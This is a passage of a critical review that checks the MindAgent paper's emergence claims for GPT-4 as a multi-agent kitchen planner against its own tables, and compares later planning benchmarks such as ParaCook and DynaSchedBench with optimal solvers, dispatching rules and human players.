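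*MindAgent* makes only one comparison with a different kind of planner, on two levels with two agents. That planner, a program trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards), scored 0.451 and 0.598. GPT-4 completed 95 and 92 percent of orders on the same levels when orders arrived at the second-slowest rate. This is some evidence that the game isn't trivial, but a poorly trained program is easy to beat, and the paper doesn't give the order arrival rate for the program's scores. A fixed script would be a clearer standard, and the visual kitchen game *DuoCook* (2026) uses one.

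### Results with two, three and four agents

The main experiments used the June 2023 version of GPT-4 at a low temperature, a setting that makes the model's choice of tokens less random. Gong and colleagues report results from three games for each setting. Averaged over all 12 levels, the shares of orders completed were as follows:

| Arrival rate | 2 agents | 3 agents | 4 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
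| Busiest | 0.318 | 0.368 | 0.349 |
| Second | 0.486 | 0.549 | 0.590 |
| Third | 0.709 | 0.791 | 0.785 |
| Fourth | 0.912 | 0.846 | 0.875 |
| Slowest | 0.937 | 0.914 | 0.859 |
| **CoS** | **0.673** | **0.694** | **0.692** |

GPT-4 could run the kitchen. When orders arrived at the slowest rate, it completed about nine out of ten, including orders for dishes it had not seen demonstrated.

The benefit of a larger team is much less clear. Three agents had the highest CoS on seven levels, four agents on three levels and two agents on the other two. But average CoS rose by only 0.021 from two agents to three. That is about one standard error, calculated from the differences on the 12 levels, so the increase could easily be due to chance.

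Individual results vary a lot. On level 2, a team of three completed 17 of 33 orders when orders came fastest, but only 4 of 24 at the next-fastest rate. One or two games in which the agents got stuck could explain the lower result.

The number of finished dishes is a better measure of what the extra agents added. At the busiest rate, there are always more orders than the team can fill, so spare agents should have plenty to do. Over all 12 levels, two agents completed 123 orders at this rate and four agents completed 137, only 11 percent more. At the second rate, the total rose from 120 to 153, just over a quarter. Queues for tools and poor planning may each explain some of the shortfall.

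At the two slowest rates, teams of two did better than larger ones. Queues for tools can't explain this, because a planner with four agents could keep two of them idle and out of the way by giving them the *noop* command for the whole game, so a perfect planner would never do worse with more agents. Unless the drop from 0.937 to 0.859 is chance, GPT-4 planned worse when it had more agents to command. Gong and colleagues likewise conclude that GPT-4 struggles when there are fewer tasks.

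Gong and colleagues changed their interpretation of the overall pattern between versions of the paper, although the scores stayed the same. In 2023, they wrote that the results confirmed that more agents lead to more efficient collaboration. The version published in 2024 gives an interpretation that fits the scores better, which is that a third agent generally helps, but performance may drop with more than three because coordinating more agents is more complex.

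Newer models suggest that the limit at three agents came at least partly from GPT-4. Amayuelas and colleagues counted completed orders in CuisineWorld with one model commanding the whole team:

| Central planner | 1 agent | 2 agents | 3 agents | 4 agents | 5 agents | 6 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20 | 37 | 33 | 48 | 34 | 40 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26 | 49 | 66 | 85 | 85 | 98 |

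With GPT-4o, the number of orders fluctuated beyond two agents. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it kept rising up to four agents and was higher still with six. So the kitchen has useful work for more than three agents, if the planner can find it. These order counts can't be compared directly with the 2023 scores, which are CoS. Both models have since been superseded.

These runs also include a single-agent baseline, which the original study lacked. Adding a second agent increased the number of completed orders by 85 percent with GPT-4o and by 88 percent with Claude. But two agents that ignored each other and seldom needed the same tool would also come close to doubling the output.

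### The same system in Minecraft

Gong and colleagues also applied MindAgent to Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and build things. Two agents, Alex and Steve, had to kill animals for chicken, mutton, beef or pork, cook the meat in a furnace and put it in a chest. The commands included killing an animal, mining a block, putting fuel or food into the furnace and taking the food out.

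In Minecraft, GPT-4 completed 19.5 percent of orders when they arrived fastest and 83.3 percent when they arrived slowest, for a CoS of 0.581. This is lower than the average of 0.673 for two agents in CuisineWorld, but the dishes and the game differ, so the gap doesn't mean that GPT-4 plans worse in Minecraft.

To prepare Minecraft for the model, the researchers rewrote the prompt to explain the game's commands, recipes and tools, and wrote code to turn the model's text into moves. They also made killed animals and mined blocks reappear nearby, so the agents didn't have to search for more. The result shows that the same control loop can run a second game once people have supplied the rules. It is weaker evidence that the model can adapt to a new game by itself. Minecraft was also hardly new to GPT-4, because players have written so much about it online.

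### Cooking with people

In another experiment, 12 people played level 3 of CuisineWorld. Each person played several times: alone, with one, two or three agents directed by the model, and with agents that chose randomly among the valid actions. The order was random so that practice and fatigue wouldn't favour any condition. The game ran on a web page and advanced one step each time the player submitted a command, so neither the player's speed nor the model's response time affected the result.

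People completed a larger share of orders with the model's agents than alone, whatever the number of agents (p < 0.001). They also had more fun and felt more productive. The share of orders completed rose somewhat with more agents, but the results with two agents (p = 0.774) and three (p = 0.231) were not significantly different from those with one.

Outperforming a person who works alone is weak evidence of good planning, because even a badly directed helper may carry something useful to the right place. A comparison with random agents could show how much the model's planning adds beyond the benefit of having a helper. Gong and colleagues describe such a comparison for predictability, and players found the model's agents more predictable than the random ones. But they don't report a separate test of whether teams with the model's agents completed more orders than teams with random agents.

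The lack of a significant gain from further agents is also weak evidence that they don't help, because only 12 people took part and the statistical test seems to have treated their results in different conditions as independent. The paper reports F(4, 55) = 28.11 for the differences between the five conditions. The 55 is the expected value for 60 results from 60 different people (60 − 5 = 55). With the same 12 people in every condition, the usual test would have 4 × 11 = 44. Treating the results as independent counts differences in skill between players as noise, which generally makes real differences between conditions harder to detect.

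The score doesn't measure how much people enjoy the game. In their comments, players often said they felt sidelined and enjoyed it less when more agents were in the kitchen.

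## MindAgent's emergence claims checked against its own data

In 2023, Gong and colleagues made three claims about emergence: that GPT-4 could plan for several agents after seeing only a fragment of a demonstration, handle several orders as they came in, and command more agents than its demonstration showed. All three are claims of emergence without task training. None concerns emergence from interaction, because MindAgent uses a central planner. The paper also compares GPT-4 with three other models, which could be relevant to emergence with scale.

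The paper lists completed and failed orders for nearly every test, so anyone can recalculate the scores and see how many orders each claim is based on.

### Planning with a two-step demonstration

Gong and colleagues ran ablations with two agents on level 3, the sushi level, to find out which parts of the prompt GPT-4 needed. In separate tests, they removed the hints, removed the feedback, and cut the demonstration to two steps.

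| Prompt | CoS | Orders completed |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 0.764 | 54 of 79 |
| Two-step demonstration | 0.710 | 49 of 79 |
| No hints | 0.714 | 44 of 72 |
| No feedback | 0.311 | 18 of 70 |

MindAgent cites the second row as evidence for what it calls "emergent zero-shot multi-agent planning". A two-step example is enough to show the input format and how to write a command, but not how to finish a dish. GPT-4 still finished one dish after another, so it can't have been copying a complete worked example.

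Because of those two steps, the prompt isn't zero-shot in the strict sense used in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. The rest of the prompt matters more, because GPT-4 still had the recipes, rules, hints and feedback. It also had a history of recent steps, so it could refer to its own successful commands once the game was under way.

The introduction to the 2023 paper goes further and says that GPT-4 can schedule agents "by merely reading simple game instructions and recipes", but none of the reported scores comes from a prompt containing only instructions and recipes.

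Removing one part at a time can also hide how much the model depends on the prompt. Suppose the planner can learn from either the hints or the full demonstration to let an agent wait beside a running tool. Removing only one would then do little harm, because the planner could still learn this from the other. Three parts that are each either complete or cut give eight possible prompts, and MindAgent tested four. A run with a two-step demonstration and no hints would show whether one had been making up for the loss of the other.

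Familiar text may also have helped GPT-4. Gong and colleagues took the rules and recipes from a fan wiki for *Overcooked!* and simplified them. GPT-4's training data may have included that wiki, and it surely included many descriptions of how to make sushi.

The more modest claim, that GPT-4 could run a kitchen without training on the game, is better supported, including by results from a related game, Overcooked-AI. According to *LLM-Coordination* (2023), agents based on GPT-4 Turbo, with no training on that game, matched or beat programs that had learned it by playing against copies of themselves. That is a harder test than MindAgent's own brief comparison with a trained program.

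### One condition with two scores

The full prompt with two agents on level 3 scores 0.764 in both the ablation and the main results, but 0.686 in the comparison with other models. Gong and colleagues don't explain the difference, which already appears in the 2023 preprint.

The gap of 0.078 is larger than the effect of removing the hints (0.050) or shortening the demonstration (0.054). Both changes would have looked like improvements if measured against 0.686.

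The counts suggest a possible cause. They are identical at three of the five arrival rates and differ at the other two:

| Arrival rate | Main results and ablation | Model comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Busiest | 10 of 26 | 10 of 26 |
| Second | 10 of 17 | 10 of 17 |
| Third | 11 of 13 | 11 of 18 |
| Fourth | 12 of 12 | 11 of 13 |
| Slowest | 11 of 11 | 11 of 11 |

The 11 of 18 is odd because orders arrive more slowly at the third rate than at the second, so fewer should be completed or fail. Fewer do in every other level 3 test with published counts. The same figure appears in the main results for level 4 at this rate. Someone may have copied it into the wrong table, which would have moved 11 of 13 down a row and pushed 12 of 12 out of the table. In that case, 0.764 is the right score, and the gap doesn't show how much results vary from run to run. If the researchers did play some of the games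 again, chance alone can change the score by more than the hints do.

The two smaller effects are uncertain because each score rests on only three games per arrival rate. GPT-4 completed 68 percent of orders with the full prompt and 61 percent without the hints. If every order were an independent trial, the standard error of that difference would be about 8 percentage points, more than the difference itself. The effect of shortening the demonstration is also smaller than its standard error. The true uncertainty is probably greater, since one stuck agent can spoil several orders in a row. Only the effect of removing the feedback, a drop of 43 points or almost six standard errors, is clearly too large to be chance.

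Gong and colleagues explain in the 2024 version that they chose level 3 for the ablation because performance there clearly rose with the number of agents. They wanted a stable benchmark, and argue that poor or erratic results on other levels could hide the effect of changing the prompt. That is a sensible reason, but level 3 is unrepresentative because GPT-4 scored higher there than on any of the other 11 levels, whatever the team size. The hints might matter more on a level where GPT-4 struggles.

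### Does relying on feedback count against planning?

Without feedback, GPT-4 completed a third as many orders. In replays, it repeated the same mistakes and stayed stuck for long periods. One could conclude that GPT-4 wasn't really planning, and that feedback from the game kept correcting it until it happened to find something that worked.

But most systems of this kind use feedback. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient LLM Grounding for Embodied Multi-Agent Collaboration*, describe two common designs. In one, the model criticizes its own plan. In the other, it tries the plan and revises it when the environment reports a problem. People also revise their plans in response to feedback, as a cook does on finding the oven occupied, and we don't usually take this as a sign that they can't plan.

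GPT-4's reliance on feedback would be less of a weakness if the feedback supplied facts that have to come from outside, such as which dish a customer has just ordered. In MindAgent, the feedback instead concerns the planner's own commands.

GPT-4 could have avoided many errors, because the prompt already contained the rules and the current state. A planner that applied the rules correctly would seldom give an impossible command, so it would perform almost as well without error messages. Even after a mistake, the history would show that nothing had changed. The large drop without feedback is therefore evidence against the claim that GPT-4 worked out valid plans from the rules alone, though it is compatible with the weaker claim that GPT-4 could plan well enough to recover once it was told what had gone wrong.

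The researchers could narrow this down by counting how many commands the game rejected for each completed order, because two planners with equal scores may rely on corrections to different degrees. They could also vary the wording of the error messages. If GPT-4 does almost as well with "command failed" as with "the pan is still in use", it can find the cause of an error by itself. If only the longer message works, the feedback is supplying part of the solution.

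Feedback also adds overhead, since every failed attempt uses another call to the model or another move in the game. Zhang, Yang and colleagues try to reduce this overhead with a separate neural network that scores each proposed action before the agents carry it out. If the score is too low, the language model has to propose another action. This reduces failed attempts, but some of the foresight then comes from the trained network.

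### Several orders at once

Gong and colleagues also credit GPT-4 with "emergent multi-task, on-the-fly planning", because it changed its priorities as new orders arrived. The evidence is that it kept completing orders it couldn't have known about in advance.

Completed orders don't show that GPT-4 set priorities, however. On level 3, two agents that simply alternated between salmon sushi and tuna sushi might fill many orders without looking at the deadlines. Level 0 has only one dish, so the agents never have to choose between dishes. At the slowest arrival rates, a team can often finish one order before the next needs attention.

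Replays of the games point the other way, since GPT-4 sometimes overlooked an order until it expired.

MindAgent's published scores allow a rough test of multi-task planning that the paper doesn't discuss. Level 3 has two sushi dishes, level 10 has three burritos, and level 11 has all five dishes.

| Agents | Sushi (level 3) | Burritos (level 10) | Sushi and burritos (level 11) |
|---|---|---|---|
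| 2 | 0.764 | 0.701 | 0.692 |
| 3 | 0.822 | 0.815 | 0.733 |
| 4 | 0.848 | 0.790 | 0.675 |

GPT-4 could handle the combined menu, which supports the basic form of the claim, but it did worse than on either menu alone. Its score was below the average for the two separate menus by 0.04 with two agents, 0.09 with three and 0.14 with four. One would expect this pattern if GPT-4 had difficulty tracking many agents and many dishes at once.

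The comparison is only suggestive, because the researchers set the intervals between orders separately for each level. The size of the last drop also depends heavily on two failed orders at the slowest rate, where the team completed 3 of 5. If both had succeeded, the drop would have been 0.06, and the steady increase with team size would have disappeared.

A direct test of prioritizing would need a log of which orders were open at each step, how long each had left, and which ones the agents worked on. One could then see whether GPT-4 gave urgent orders more attention than a planner that always takes the oldest order first.

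### More agents than the demonstration showed

In the main experiments, the demonstration had the same number of agents as the game. To test whether GPT-4 could handle more agents than its example showed, Gong and colleagues gave it a two-agent demonstration and had it command three or four agents on level 3.

| Agents in the game | Agents in the demonstration | CoS | Orders completed |
|---|---|---|---|
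| 4 | 4 | 0.848 | 71 of 88 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.851 | 70 of 88 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.822 | 61 of 81 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.775 | 57 of 81 |

With four agents, the score was 0.003 higher with the smaller demonstration. The 2024 paper describes this result as better, but the team with the higher score completed one order fewer, which is possible because the score gives every arrival rate equal weight. With three agents, the score was 0.047 lower with the smaller demonstration. The difference was four orders out of 81, which could also be chance.

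The paper suggests that the task suits teams of two or four, and that GPT-4 can divide four agents into two independent pairs. This would explain why the two-agent demonstration worked less well for three agents, who can't split into pairs, than for four. But the difference between three and four agents may not be real, and the paper doesn't report which agents worked together.

A record of the agents' actions could settle whether GPT-4 split the four agents into two independent pairs. A handover occurs when one agent puts an ingredient into a tool and another takes it out. Four agents can form six pairs, and any division into two teams of two includes two of them, so about a third of handovers would occur within teams if agents shared work at random. If GPT-4 had formed two independent pairs, nearly all handovers would occur within them. To avoid finding teams in random data, a researcher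 should identify the pairs from the first half of each game and count handovers in the second half. The record would also show whether the agents handed anything over at all, since each of the four could make sushi alone.

A simpler explanation for the four-agent result is that GPT-4 may have used the demonstration mostly to learn the format of a command, since cutting it to two steps had little measurable effect. A model that can write a command for agent 2 can write one for agent 4, whose name and position are in the state description. A demonstration with a single agent would help to test this, because it contains the format but no division of labour. If four agents still did just as well, GPT-4 can't have learned from the demonstration how to divide the work.

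The result still has some value under this explanation, because GPT-4 had to find work for two extra agents and probably did. Given a two-agent demonstration each time, it scored 0.764 with two agents, 0.775 with three and 0.851 with four.

In the 2023 preprint, Gong and colleagues drew the wider conclusion from this test that collaboration became more efficient as the number of agents grew, and called this GPT-4's "emergent collaboration prowess". The score rose with each additional agent on only two of the twelve levels, 3 and 5, and on level 5 the fourth agent added just 0.003. On levels 2 and 4, the score fell with each additional agent. If team size made no difference, chance would produce a steady rise on about one level in six, or two of the twelve.

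### GPT-4 compared with other models

On level 3, the researchers also tested Claude 2, GPT-3.5 (the model behind ChatGPT at the time) and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

| Agents | GPT-4 | Claude 2 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.686 | 0.313 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.822 | 0.372 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.848 | 0.473 | 0 | 0 |

MindAgent's comparison can't show that model size caused the gap between the two models that scored zero and the two that scored well above it. The gap looks like emergence with scale, but the models came from three companies and differed in much more than size.

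A score of zero also shows little about how close a model came. GPT-3.5 completed none of the 198 orders counted for it in the tables, but under all-or-nothing scoring, a model would also score zero if it chopped the fish correctly every time but never delivered the sushi, or if it had a good plan but wrote its commands in a form the program couldn't read. The number of valid commands and finished ingredients would distinguish these cases.

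All four models received the same prompt, which the paper presents as a fair comparison. According to an appendix added in the 2024 version, Gong and colleagues started with a neutral prompt, found that only GPT-4 and Claude gave reasonable plans, and then refined it for those two. An identical prompt can therefore still favour some models. The researchers also tried to tailor prompts to the other models, with little success, which makes it less likely that wording explains the whole gap. However, the paper doesn't report how many prompts they tried or how those prompts scored.

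Newer results are further evidence that size isn't the whole explanation. In 2025, Amayuelas and colleagues ran the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 in CuisineWorld, where it completed 14 orders with one agent and 40 with six. The Llama 2 model that scored zero had the same number of parameters. The newer set-up was easier in one respect, because each copy of the model controlled only one agent, while Llama 2 had to command the whole team. Even so, much of the improvement is probably due to Llama 3.1's better training.

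The runs with one agent allow a cleaner comparison between models, because there is nobody else to command.

| Model | Parameters | Orders completed with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | about 8 billion (estimate) | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 32 billion | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 14 |
| GPT-4o | about 200 billion (estimate) | 20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | not given | 26 |

Among the first four models, each doubling in size goes with about four more completed orders. This regularity is probably partly luck, since the models come from different companies and two of the sizes are estimates. But these results give no reason to think that the ability to run this kitchen appears abruptly at a certain size.

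### How the claims changed between versions

The MindAgent paper has at least three versions: the 2023 preprint, a draft on Microsoft's website, and the version published at a conference in 2024. Several of its claims became weaker in later versions, including the claim that more agents help.

In the preprint's abstract, Gong and colleagues say that they built MindAgent to evaluate "planning and coordination emergent capabilities". In the Microsoft draft, that sentence lacks the word "emergent", but they still say that more agents make collaboration more efficient and praise GPT-4's emergent collaboration. By 2024, they had removed both statements and replaced the praise with the explanation about two pairs.

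The published version also changed the conclusions about human players and Minecraft. The researchers had expected human players to get more done with more AI agents. The earlier versions report only that the difference wasn't significant, while the published one states that the experiment couldn't confirm the hypothesis. The preprint calls the Minecraft results "compelling evidence" that the system can adapt to other games. The published version says the results show that adaptation is feasible when people put the necessary knowledge, such as recipes, into the prompt.

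The 2024 version also adds a limitations section, which lists GPT-4's heavy reliance on feedback and its sensitivity to the prompt. It cites ablations for both, the same ones the paper uses as evidence of emergence. The paper keeps its section on emergent abilities and the word "emergent" in its title, *MindAgent: Emergent Gaming Interaction*.

### Comparisons the study left out

The study shows that the June 2023 version of GPT-4 could direct up to four agents in a text-based kitchen it hadn't been trained on and fill a steady stream of orders after seeing only two steps of an example. This was notable in 2023, and two of the other three models tested couldn't complete a single order. It is harder to judge how good the planning was, because the study has no simple scheduler to compare it with.

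A rule such as "work on the oldest order and send the nearest free agent" would use the same recipes and description of the state as GPT-4. GPT-4's results on level 3 would be unremarkable if the rule scored 0.8 there, but impressive if it scored 0.3. Gong and colleagues had part of what they needed for this comparison, because they set the intervals between orders with a search program that found the best sequence of steps for one agent. They didn't let it play the game, or calculate an optimum even for a short game in which the planner knows all the orders in advance.

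MindAgent also did not test other wordings of the prompt. Its ablations removed information rather than rewording it. GPT-4's prompt had been refined over several rounds and repeated important rules more than once. Testing a version with the same recipes, rules and hints in new sentences would show whether GPT-4 was using the information or depended on that particular text. Running five such versions with the same orders would also measure how much the score varies when only the wording changes.

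## Schedules compared with the optimum, simple rules and people

A language model that fills 70 percent of a kitchen's orders is scheduling nearly optimally if orders arrive too fast for any schedule to fill more than 72 percent. But if people fill every order at the first attempt, the same result means the model does poorly at a task they find easy.

MindAgent (2023) reported scores without comparing them with an optimum, a fixed rule or a human planner. Four benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 include some of these comparisons, but none includes all three for the same task.

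### ParaCook: a kitchen with distances

Zhang and colleagues released ParaCook in October 2025. Its kitchen is a grid of squares, and walking one square takes one unit of time. Chopping takes 4 units, cooking in a pot 16 and cooking in a pan 24, while picking things up and putting them down takes no time. Agents can pass through each other, but each can hold only one item and must stand next to a workstation to use it. The 360 cases cover every combination of six types of dish, orders of one to four dishes, teams of one to three agents and five random layouts.

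In ParaCook's basic test, one model plans for all the agents. It reads the layout, the recipes and the order, then writes every agent's complete list of actions before any of them moves. Unlike GPT-4 in MindAgent, it can't correct itself after an error message. In a second version, the prompt also asks for step-by-step reasoning. Both prompts tell the model to keep several agents working at the same time, so a model that divides the work is partly following instructions.

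A run succeeds only if the agents complete every dish in the order. There are two measures of speed. The first averages the completion time over all cases and counts a failure as the longest time allowed. The second covers only successful runs and gives each time as a percentage of that limit, so it can make a model look faster than it is if the model succeeds only on the easier cases. On the hard level, DeepSeek V3.2-Exp took 26.4 percent of the limit and GPT-5 took 27.3 percent, but DeepSeek completed only 22 percent of the cases and GPT-5 completed 45 percent.

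| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Average | Average with step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81% | 69% | 45% | 65% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 55% | 27% | 47% | 47% |
| DeepSeek V3.2-Exp | 67% | 48% | 22% | 45% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 27% | 13% | 0% | 13% | 23% |
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 7% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% |

The models are all from 2025, although Zhang and colleagues published the benchmark in a conference volume in July 2026. Asking for reasoning didn't help every model. Gemini did worse on the easy and medium levels when asked to reason, but better on the hard one.

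Success rates fell as the team grew. The actions in a plan for several agents have to fit together in timing as well as content. If one agent chops a tomato and another cooks it, the second agent's list of actions has to include a wait of the right length, and the model must work this out without seeing either agent move.

### People in the same kitchen

People completed every case in the subset that Zhang and colleagues gave them. On the same cases, GPT-5 completed 80 percent of the easy ones, all of the medium ones and 50 percent of the hard ones. With step-by-step reasoning, it completed 90, 100 and 40 percent. ParaCook compares the perfect human record on hard cases with 57 percent for GPT-5, but the 57 percent comes from the full set of cases. Success rates on the small subset are all multiples of 10 percent, which suggests about ten cases per level, so the drop from 50 to 40 percent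 on hard cases may be a single case.

The comparison also favoured people in one way. They read the same instructions as the models, but they also had a display showing the map, the agents' positions and the state of every workstation, all of which the models had to derive from text.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues took a sample of the cases and let each model plan a batch of actions, see how the kitchen had changed and then plan the next batch. Claude Opus 4.1 completed 96 percent of easy cases, compared with 55 percent when it reasoned step by step but had to write the whole plan in advance. On hard cases, its completion rate rose from 0 to 25 percent. GPT-5 gained nothing on easy cases, did better on hard ones and did worse on medium ones. The two sets of cases weren't identical, so small differences mean little, but Claude's gain on easy cases is too large to dismiss. It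 scored low in the basic test largely because it failed to keep track of a kitchen it couldn't see.

GPT-5's successful runs on hard cases took 88 units of time on average, while people's took 74. Walking accounts for nearly all of the difference (74 units for GPT-5 and 61 for people). The game computes the shortest path to any destination, so the extra walking must come from the choice of which agent goes to which workstation, and in what order. That choice is part of scheduling when workstations are some distance apart. The true gap may be larger, because GPT-5 probably succeeded on the easier of the hard cases.

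### False parallelism

ParaCook's evidence for false parallelism, in which one agent works while the others wait, comes partly from agent utilization. This is the share of time that each agent is active, averaged over the team. If one of two agents is always active and the other never is, utilization is

(100% + 0%) / 2 = 50%.

With three agents, it would be 33 percent. In successful runs on medium cases, average utilization was 52 percent for Claude Opus 4.1 and 84 percent for GPT-5. Low utilization isn't proof by itself, because an agent may have a good reason to wait, such as a boiling pot.

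A schedule can have high utilization and still include unnecessary walking. GPT-5's successful hard runs consisted of 74 units of walking, 10 of chopping and similar work, and 4 of waiting. Walking and work together make up 95 percent of that time, close to the 94 percent utilization that ParaCook gives for GPT-5 on the human subset. Walking therefore evidently counts as activity, and an agent that only walked back and forth would have full utilization. On the human subset, people had slightly lower utilization than GPT-5 (91 percent) but finished sooner.

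Utilization therefore can't replace a record of which agent did which steps.

### The same problem as a list of steps

ParaCook's most informative comparison leaves out the kitchen setting. The models received only the kind of abstract step list that Zhang and colleagues also gave their exact solver, and had to assign the steps to agents and order them.

| Model | Valid abstract schedules | Time above the optimum | Success in the full kitchen |
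|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 1.8% | 47% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 2.4% | 65% |
| DeepSeek | 97% | 2.9% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 100% | 8.6% | 13% |
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 78% | 11.9% | 2% |

The DeepSeek row combines two versions, since a model listed as DeepSeek-Reasoner did the abstract tasks. Small differences between models are also unreliable, because the averages must cover somewhat different sets of tasks. In another column, Gemini has a shorter average time than the solver, which is impossible if both worked on the same tasks and the solver's schedules were optimal.

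Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a valid schedule for every abstract task, and its schedules took less than 9 percent longer than necessary, yet it failed every hard case in the kitchen when it had to plan everything in advance. The models could decide which step should come first but had trouble turning that decision into a long list of valid moves in the kitchen.

The error logs support this reading, because none of the three main types of error is a mistake about the order of work. The errors were sending an agent to a square that a workstation already occupied, using a workstation from too far away, and picking something up with full hands. Even if each move has only a 1 percent chance of being invalid, independently of the others, a list of 60 moves fails about 45 percent of the time.

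Zhang and colleagues also had the models write out the dependencies between steps before planning the moves. This should help if the difficulty is finding the right order, but GPT-5 did no better than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and Gemini did worse.

Coming within 2 percent of the optimum is more impressive the harder the abstract tasks were. A lone agent that never has to wait for anything finishes at the same time whatever order it chooses, so every valid schedule for such a task is optimal. Zhang and colleagues compared the models with the solver but not with a simple rule. If a rule such as "start the longest remaining chain of steps first" also came within 2 percent, the result would show little more than that the models can produce valid schedules.

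Invalid moves may be a smaller problem for newer models. *CoCoBench* (August 2026), a test in which models plan for several simulated agents, reports a success rate of 84.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model made an average of 19.2 calls per run to carry out 18.4 steps, so the simulation must have accepted nearly all of its commands. CoCoBench uses different tasks from ParaCook, so their success rates can't be compared directly.

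### Priority dispatching rules

Many factories schedule work with priority dispatching rules. Whenever a machine in a job shop becomes free, a dispatching rule ranks the waiting jobs by one criterion, and the machine starts the job at the top. The rule doesn't search through possible schedules or look ahead.

Suppose a workshop has one saw and one paint booth. A table needs 3 minutes of sawing and 6 of painting, and a chair needs 2 minutes of sawing and 1 of painting. Both are waiting for the saw.

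| Rule | First at the saw | Table ready | Chair ready | Makespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest step first | Chair | 11 min | 3 min | 11 min |
| Most remaining work first | Table | 9 min | 10 min | 10 min |

The second rule gives the shorter makespan because the paint booth starts its longest job sooner. But under the first rule, the two pieces are ready after 7 minutes on average instead of 9.5. Which rule is better depends on the goal, and the ranking may change with a different set of jobs.

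*DynaSchedBench* (Cao, Yuan and Liu, 2026) compared ten language models with such rules on 70 simulated factory problems. New jobs arrive and machines break down during the simulation. More than one machine may be able to do the same step, so the scheduler has to choose both a job and a machine. Combining eight rules for choosing the job with three for choosing the machine gave 24 rules. Each language model saw two worked examples in the prompt and chose one assignment at a time.

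Cao and colleagues published the results in May 2026. They compared each makespan with the shortest one any tested method found for the same problem.

| Scheduler | Average time above the best schedule found |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.01% |
| **Best rule** | **1.11%** |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.34% |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.45% |
| Kimi K2 | 1.46% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.52% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.65% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.68% |
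| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1.76% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 1.88% |
| GPT-5 mini | 1.93% |
| **Median rule** | **1.94%** |
| **Worst rule** | **51.52%** |

Only Qwen3-8B had a lower average than the best rule, and the difference of 0.1 percentage points could easily be due to chance (the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.53 points better to 0.39 points worse). The averages of the other nine models were between those of the best rule and the median rule.

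Matching a good rule was easy here. Half of the 24 rules came within 2 percent of the best schedule found, so a scheduler that only avoids poor choices will end up in the same range as the models. The best schedule found is also a weaker reference than ParaCook's solver, because it may be far from the optimum. If every method misses the same opportunity, such as holding a machine free for an urgent job that is about to arrive, the loss won't show up in the table.

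The worst rule always takes the shortest step first and gives it to the machine that can do it fastest. It probably does badly because jobs queue for the fast machines while slower ones stand idle. Suppose three boards need cutting, and a fast saw takes 2 minutes per board and a slow saw takes 3. Cutting all three on the fast saw takes 6 minutes, but the job takes only 4 if one board goes to the slow saw.

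All ten models avoided this problem without being told which rule suits the factory. That could be useful to a manager who doesn't know whether a rule will do well or run 50 percent over. However, a manager with a simulator can test all 24 rules with very little effort and keep the best one.

Within the Qwen3 family, the models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters produced schedules that differed from the best one found by 1.45, 1.01, 1.34 and 1.65 percent, so the largest model did worst. These results show no sign of scheduling ability emerging with scale, but there was little room for it to appear because even the smallest model came close to the best schedule. Several of the commercial models were the cheaper versions in their families, so it remains unclear how the strongest models of 2026 would compare with the best rule.

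### The observability paradox

Cao and colleagues also varied how much the prompt told the model about the factory. The basic version gave the state of each machine and the usual length of each step. A richer version added summaries such as queue lengths, the time left before due dates and the number of breakdowns. The fullest version added facts from the simulation's design, including scores for likely bottlenecks and the target for overall workload.

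With step-by-step reasoning, the average gap above the best schedule found was 1.9 percent for the basic prompt, 0.65 percent for the prompt with summaries and 1.66 percent for the fullest prompt. Cao and colleagues call this an "observability paradox", because the model could see more with the fullest prompt than with the summaries but did worse.

The averages are weak evidence for the paradox. The fullest prompt did worse than the summaries by 1.01 points, but its standard error is 1.02 points, compared with 0.14 for the summaries. A single schedule out of 70 that was about 70 percent too long would explain the larger error, since it would add about 1 point to the average and produce a standard error of about 1 point. Without that schedule, the average for the fullest prompt would be around 0.65 percent, the same as with the summaries. The medians, which one bad schedule hardly affects,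 are 0.25 and 0.35 percent.

A follow-up test with Qwen3-8B on 42 problems gave a similar result. Cao and colleagues added one element at a time to the prompt with summaries. Meaningless filler text, the workload targets and the bottleneck scores each changed the average makespan by 0.2 percent or less, as did reformatting the fullest prompt, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The largest increases in makespan on single problems were 3.7 percent with the bottleneck scores and 4.6 percent with the new format. Cao and colleagues conclude that richer prompts occasionally cause bad schedules, a weaker claim than the name "paradox" suggests.

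The usefulness of the extra facts is also doubtful. Queue lengths help a scheduler decide which job to start now, but knowing that the designers aimed for a workload of 85 percent helps little. The experiment supports the claim that extra text in a prompt doesn't automatically help, even when all of it is true.

In one version, the model could ask for details of a possible assignment or simulate the result before deciding. This didn't help either. It roughly tripled the text that the model processed, while the average stayed about the same (2.0 percent, compared with 1.9 without these tools).

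### Errors about order and errors about resources

A cooking schedule can violate a dependency, for example by putting vegetables in the pan before they are chopped, or exceed a resource limit, for example by sending two agents to one stove. A score that counts only finished dishes does not distinguish between these mistakes.

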